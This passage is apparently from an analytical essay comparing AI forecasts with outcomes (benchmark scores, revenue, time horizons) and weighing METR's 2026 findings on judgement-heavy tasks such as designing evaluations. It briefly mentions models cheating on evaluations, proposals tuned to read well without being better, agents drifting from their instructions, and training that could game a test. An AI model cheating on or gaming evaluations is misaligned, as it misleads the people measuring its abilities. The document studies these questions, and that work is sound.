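| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027*, 2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | *AI 2027*, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
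| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Survey median | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | Survey median | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | Survey median | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Longest time horizon, end of 2026 | Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours | 12 hours by February |

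The forecasts were too low more often than too high, but both errors are common enough that it would be risky to simply adjust every forecast in one direction. Cotra answered the same survey and overestimated nearly every benchmark, with FrontierMath as the main exception. If she had corrected for that in January 2026 by lowering her forecast for time horizons, she would have increased its error, because it was already too low.

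### Do trends predict better than failures?

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast how agents would do in January 2026. They first fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time, using chess-style ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating a model's rating to its score on a benchmark. They used the line to predict a rating for a given date and the curve to convert that rating into a score.

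In this method, an agent's failures are data points near the bottom of the curve. Forecasters use a score of 5% together with the scores of earlier and later models to help find where the curve starts to rise, rather than judging agents by that score alone.

The forecasters made one forecast for agents using their own plain scaffold and another for agents using the best published scaffolds. RE-Bench, the third benchmark in the table, consists of machine learning research problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong human solution gets 1.

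| Benchmark | Best score, late 2024 | Forecast, weak elicitation | Forecast, strong elicitation | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% within weeks) | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The best reported scores are a fair test of the forecasts for strong elicitation, which were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The method's typical error was about 10 points when Pimpale and colleagues tried it on older results, so only the Cybench miss was larger than usual.

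The forecast for weak elicitation on SWE-bench Verified was clearly too low. Mini-SWE-agent scored 65% in July 2025, 11 points above the forecast for the following January. Pimpale and colleagues had also expected agents in a plain scaffold to reach 90% almost two years after the best agents, but the gap between plain and elaborate scaffolds soon became much smaller. They had warned that progress might be faster than they forecast, because they had fitted their curves mostly to models from before the rise of reasoning models, which use extra computation to think before answering. On RE-Bench they expected agents to match the human solution around December 2026, a year too late. Their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any outcome would have fallen inside it. The 1.13 score also comes from only five of the seven problems.

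A forecaster who took the failures of late 2024 as a limit would have predicted no change, and would have missed by at least 9 points on SWE-bench Verified, 47 on Cybench and about 0.5 on RE-Bench. Forecasts from the trend were closer on all three, even though the RE-Bench forecast assumed little elicitation. They were also slightly closer than the survey's median on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but the survey respondents' forecast of 1.1 for RE-Bench was almost exactly right.

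Extrapolating a trend is not always the better method. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either a trend or a forecast of no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the tournament's questions, many of which were about rare events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Trends help most with something already moving at a measurable rate, as scores on agent benchmarks were by 2025. In April 2023, forecasters had no such record for agents to extrapolate from.

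### Over-reading failure or underestimating growth

Underestimating growth seems to explain more of the forecasters' errors than reading too much into failure. If the main problem had been reading too much into failure, forecasts should have been too low where models almost always failed and about right elsewhere. But the survey's forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, even though the best score was 2% when the survey opened (it jumped to 24% within weeks, and some respondents knew this). Its revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure, although the companies' sales were already growing fast and there was no failure to misread. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours is a similar case.

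Some forecasters did read too much into failure. A few dozen people in the survey explained their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI found that many of them cited the test's difficulty instead of extending the trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on hacking tests, which is a mistake about companies rather than AI. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, but models passed 55% in 2023.

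The forecasts that were too high were mostly for SWE-bench Verified, where the best model had already reached 72%. Scores usually rise more slowly near the top of a benchmark, and some forecasters seem to have expected the rapid gains in the middle to last longer than they did. The survey, *AI 2027* and Pimpale and colleagues all overestimated scores on this one benchmark in the same year, so we should count their errors as a single surprise.

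The choice of questions also affects the record. People usually build a benchmark from tasks that models can't do yet but that a computer can check, and companies then train their models on such tasks. The forecasts resolve on the best score anyone reports, so one successful attempt counts even if many others fail. Progress is therefore likely to be faster on benchmarks than on work nobody has turned into a test.

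In August 2026, Cotra scored ten tasks from her other predictions for the year in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, and estimated that AI was reaching them 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was far ahead, with several systems getting perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad. But she couldn't find a clear case of an agent organising a child's birthday party, the task people had been giving AutoGPT three years earlier. She had given this about an 80% chance of happening by December. Planning a wedding was "very clearly far" from happening. She noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

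Broader collections of questions would help show whether forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI in 2019, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023 (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. Forecasters also don't underestimate every technology. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

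On measurable tasks where AI is already improving, people who forecast little change have usually been wrong, and extrapolating recent trends has been more accurate. This record is much weaker evidence about tasks where nobody has measured any improvement.

### Two readings of the same history

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind that autumn and now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He cites recent progress on work that a computer can check, such as mathematics, and evidence that AI already speeds up AI research.

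His view of the failures stayed the same. For a year and a half he had argued that models lack basic abilities to learn and that this makes them less useful at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, he still called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. But he now expected such weaknesses to end sooner, because he thinks automated research will produce many years of progress in one. He still treats the failures as evidence about today's systems, but no longer as strong evidence about when somebody will reach the goal.

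Ege Erdil, a co-founder of a company that aims to automate all work, gives more weight to what AI still does badly. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu put artificial general intelligence three decades away. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* lists Erdil's reasons for expecting very fast economic growth to come similarly late: slow progress in agency and common sense, difficulty with routine physical work, and failures at simple tasks that depend on context. By November 2026 his median forecast for full automation was 2040. These forecasts cover different milestones, so we can't say how many years his view has shifted, but he seems to expect large changes sooner than he did.

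In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives more than 50%. Their odds differ by a factor of at least four, which both consider a fairly small disagreement. Even Erdil's figure is far above the 8% that Davidson's method gave in 2021 for artificial general intelligence by 2036.

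For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Suppose Kokotajlo's view implies a 50% chance of superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's implies 10% (the second number is only an illustration). If the year ends without it, a reader who had found the two views equally plausible should give Kokotajlo's a 36% chance of being right. That drop would be much larger than the change AutoGPT's failure justified in the forecast for 2026.

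## Weighing a present failure: tasks that need judgement

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree partly about how much to conclude from what AI still does badly. A recent example comes from METR's 20 November 2026 report on how public models did on work that software can't grade. Forecasters have to weigh this failure without knowing whether it will be gone in two years or still be there in ten, as people had to do with AutoGPT's failures in April 2023.

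### Two tasks without an answer key

Kinniment and colleagues were looking for signs that AI can speed up AI research. In one task, models had to design new evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do), and METR's researchers scored the designs. A program can check whether such a test runs, but not whether it measures anything worth knowing or whether a model could pass it by a trick. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble what researchers do when they choose an experiment or decide whether a colleague's reasoning is sound.

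According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring arguments. But the same article also indicates that the designs have improved over the past year. METR now calls Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", while those of the models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both judgements can be true if a design can just clear METR's bar without being one its staff would use.

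Newsroom America also doesn't give the number of designs METR's staff turned down, and "none" means little without it. If they turned down five independent designs, the true rate of useful ones could still be as high as 45%. If they turned down fifty, it is probably below 6%.

Five questions help to turn a result like this into a forecast:

- What failed: the system, the method or the goal?
- How hard did the testers try to bring the ability out?
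- Did later models do better than earlier ones?
- What caused the failure, and is something that would remove it already growing?
- How probable was the failure if the ability is two years away, and how probable if it is ten?

### What failed

METR's results are direct evidence about a few systems, the public models of 2026 in the scaffolds METR gave them. They are weaker evidence about the method of pretraining a language model, training it further by reinforcement learning and running it in a loop with tools, because nobody has tried every way of training such a model on judgement. Some other method might also achieve the goal of AI that can do AI research without people.

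Today's agents can do some of the work of research, so "AI can't do research" would be too broad a claim even about them. In a related experiment, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation to work on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. They completed all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The papers' authors, who graded the results, rejected both of the agents' papers outright. The agents had misjudged how good research must be to be worth publishing. They responded unimaginatively to shortcomings in a study's design and were bad at backing out of dead ends. They also kept poor track of their resources and drifted from their instructions, as AutoGPT had.

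Two papers are a tiny sample. Still, the agents of 2023 could not get through the steps of a long job, whereas these agents carried out the steps but chose badly among them.

A fair comparison also requires knowing how well people do at the same task. If METR's staff would reject most evaluations that experienced researchers propose, a low acceptance rate for AI proposals is weaker evidence against the AI. MYCIN's score, for example, would have looked mediocre if the specialists had not also graded human doctors.

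### How hard the testers tried

METR has more practice at elicitation than almost anyone. When it measures a time horizon, it uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix any spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, and checks whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. If METR's staff took similar care with the judgement tasks, a broken tool or a cut-off prompt is unlikely to explain the result.

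But this procedure depends on quick scoring. METR estimates that about a thousand runs would take roughly a day if nothing broke. If a researcher needed half an hour to judge one evaluation design, judging a thousand would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Testers can therefore try far fewer prompts and scaffolds on tasks that need judgement, and they may easily miss one that would have helped as much as the changes in the poem experiment did.

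METR's (2024) guidelines on elicitation cautioned that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tools might achieve, and that many people will be trying to get more out of a widely used model. Suppose a forecaster put the chance that current models can design useful evaluations at 20% before METR tested them. If the test had a 30% chance of missing that ability, and was certain to find nothing if the ability was absent, then a test that found nothing should lower the forecaster's estimate to 7%. That is a large drop, but it concerns only what these models can do today.

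### Progress between model generations

The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" within a year is the best available sign that the failure is not permanent, but forecasters can't extrapolate much from two verbal descriptions. METR's researchers may also have become stricter or more lenient, and models may have learned to write proposals that read well without being better ideas. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

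Figures from inside the AI companies suggest slower progress on messy work than on tidy benchmarks. In the same week as METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. Naam adds that the time horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and concludes that the gap is widening. But this is only indirect evidence, because employees' tasks differ from METR's in many ways besides the need for judgement, such as how much knowledge of the company they require.

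### What caused the failure

The usual explanation for why agents fail at tasks that need judgement is that these tasks have no answer key. METR's older results can't show whether this is right, because they come from tasks that were scored automatically. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for "sensible value judgments". METR's well-known trend in time horizons is therefore based on tasks that need unusually little judgement.

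*Exploring the capabilities spike* looked in those results for features of tasks that would explain why agents are strong at some and weak at others. Only one feature, whether a task needs only known approaches, had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it barely passed the significance threshold on one of the measures. The author still believes that agents' abilities are very uneven, and suspects that the unevenness is more noticeable outside METR's collection. That is plausible, because every task in the collection was scored automatically, so the results don't show how agents perform on tasks without automatic scoring.

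The missing answer key thus remains a plausible but unproven cause of the failure. People who accept this explanation still disagree about whether the failure will last.

### The case that it will last

Reinforcement learning requires a great many judgements about which of an agent's runs were better. If a company trains an agent on a million attempts at fixing bugs, programs can mark them all. People would need about 250 years of full-time work to mark a million evaluation designs at half an hour each, and their marks would only be opinions. Researchers may not know whether an evaluation was any good until months later, after they have used it on several models.

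A company could train a second model to imitate the human markers and let it score the rest of the work. But METR's result on philosophical arguments suggests that models are also worse than people at marking. An agent that learns from a poor marker will get better at whatever that marker scores highly, which need not be good judgement.

On this reading, success at coding and mathematics is a bad guide to success at other tasks. METR (2026) observed in January that any task a program can grade can also become a training exercise, and that companies train their models extensively on such exercises. This makes it hard to build an automatically graded test that doesn't overestimate how well models do real work. A forecaster who extends benchmark trends to tasks that need judgement assumes that progress will be as fast without this kind of training as with it.

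More computation would hardly have helped the 2017 agents that clicked at random, but pretraining later made their approach work. Anyone who thinks agents will keep failing at tasks that need judgement has to explain why nothing similar will happen again.

### The case that it will close

Language models have already learned a good deal that no program could grade. They became much better at answering vague requests helpfully after training on examples and human ratings, even though no answer key exists for such replies. They also learned much of the common sense that Lenat had wanted to write down by hand, just from predicting text. Nobody had to define good judgement first in either case.

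An earlier gap between passing a test and doing useful work has also narrowed. *METR research update algorithmic vs holistic evaluation* describes how early-2025 agents did on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Their code often worked, but the projects could not easily have used it as it stood, because of poor tests, formatting or general quality. Less than two years later, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so agents must have overcome a good part of this, even allowing for the people who direct and review the work. The precedent is imperfect because the experiment was small, and because a program can check formatting and much of the testing, which makes these faults easier to train away than dull research ideas.

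METR has also estimated time horizons in fields other than software. It found similar exponential trends at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If judgement follows the same pattern, agents are some years further behind at it than at software but improving at a similar rate. But those other fields mostly had answers that somebody could check, so the results don't settle the dispute over whether judgement follows the pattern.

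The strongest reason to expect an early end to the failure is that AI research itself may be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the old pace, an ability that would have taken ten years to arrive would take five. METR thought that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research, and it observed no bottleneck that would stop it.

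Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to interpret much of it. Agents' lack of judgement may also limit the progress that is supposed to overcome it. If research needs that judgement, faster engineering will help only until people can no longer decide quickly enough what to build. METR had seen no such limit by October, which is evidence against this worry but doesn't rule it out.

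### Two years away or ten

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations. He told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work. By Bayes' rule, someone who expected the failure should hardly change their forecast because of it. This applies to enthusiasts too. They could also have expected the failure, because an ability can be close to arriving and still barely show.

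Suppose that agents have the ability once METR's staff find half of their designs useful, and that their judgement improves as fast as their time horizon, which doubles about every 3.6 months. Their judgement would then improve about a hundredfold in two years. So if agents will have the ability in two years, the work is now about a hundred times beyond their reach, and on METR's time-horizon curve (with β set to 1) only about 1% of their designs would be useful today. A handful of failures could not show whether the ability was two years away or ten.

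Now suppose judgement improves a quarter as fast, because the quick feedback is missing. It would then improve only about threefold in two years, so if the ability is two years away, agents should already produce a useful design about a quarter of the time. The table assumes that METR's staff graded ten independent designs and found none useful, and that the forecaster initially thought the ability was equally likely to be two or ten years away. The number of designs and both rates of progress are illustrative.

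| | Judgement improves as fast as the time horizon | Judgement improves a quarter as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Useful designs today, if the ability is two years away | 1% | 24% |
| Useful designs today, if it is ten years away | practically 0 | 0.3% |
| Chance that all ten fail, if two years away | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Chance that all ten fail, if ten years away | practically 1 | 0.97 |
| Probability of "two years" before the test | 50% | 50% |
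| Probability of "two years" after the test | 48% | 6% |

The same failure therefore means almost nothing to a forecaster who thinks judgement is improving quickly, and a great deal to one who thinks it is improving slowly. This is why both camps can take METR's result as confirming their view.

The 6% is too low for real use, because ten designs from similar models share many of the same weaknesses. If they are equivalent to only three independent attempts, the figure is 31%. The result depends most on whether "borderline above the bar" counts as "useful", and so as a success. If METR's staff would have used just one of the ten designs, the forecaster in the right-hand column should go up to 87% instead of down to 6%.

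Someone who thinks the failure will last may reject both columns. If good judgement needs a training method that nobody has invented, there is no steady rate of improvement to extrapolate, and the date depends on when someone invents the method. We could then infer very little about the date from METR's result, just as we could infer little from AutoGPT's failure about when companies would train models to act as agents.

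Repeating the test could settle much of this by the end of 2027. METR would need about a hundred AI designs, mixed with designs by people, and graders who don't know which are which. If the ability is two years away from now, the graders should find about 9 of the AI designs useful at the end of 2027 if models improve at the faster rate, and about 36 if they improve at the slower one. If it is ten years away, they should find none, or perhaps one. METR would also have to keep a different judgement task private, because a company that learned to reward good evaluation designs could raise its models' score on this test without improving their judgement about anything else.
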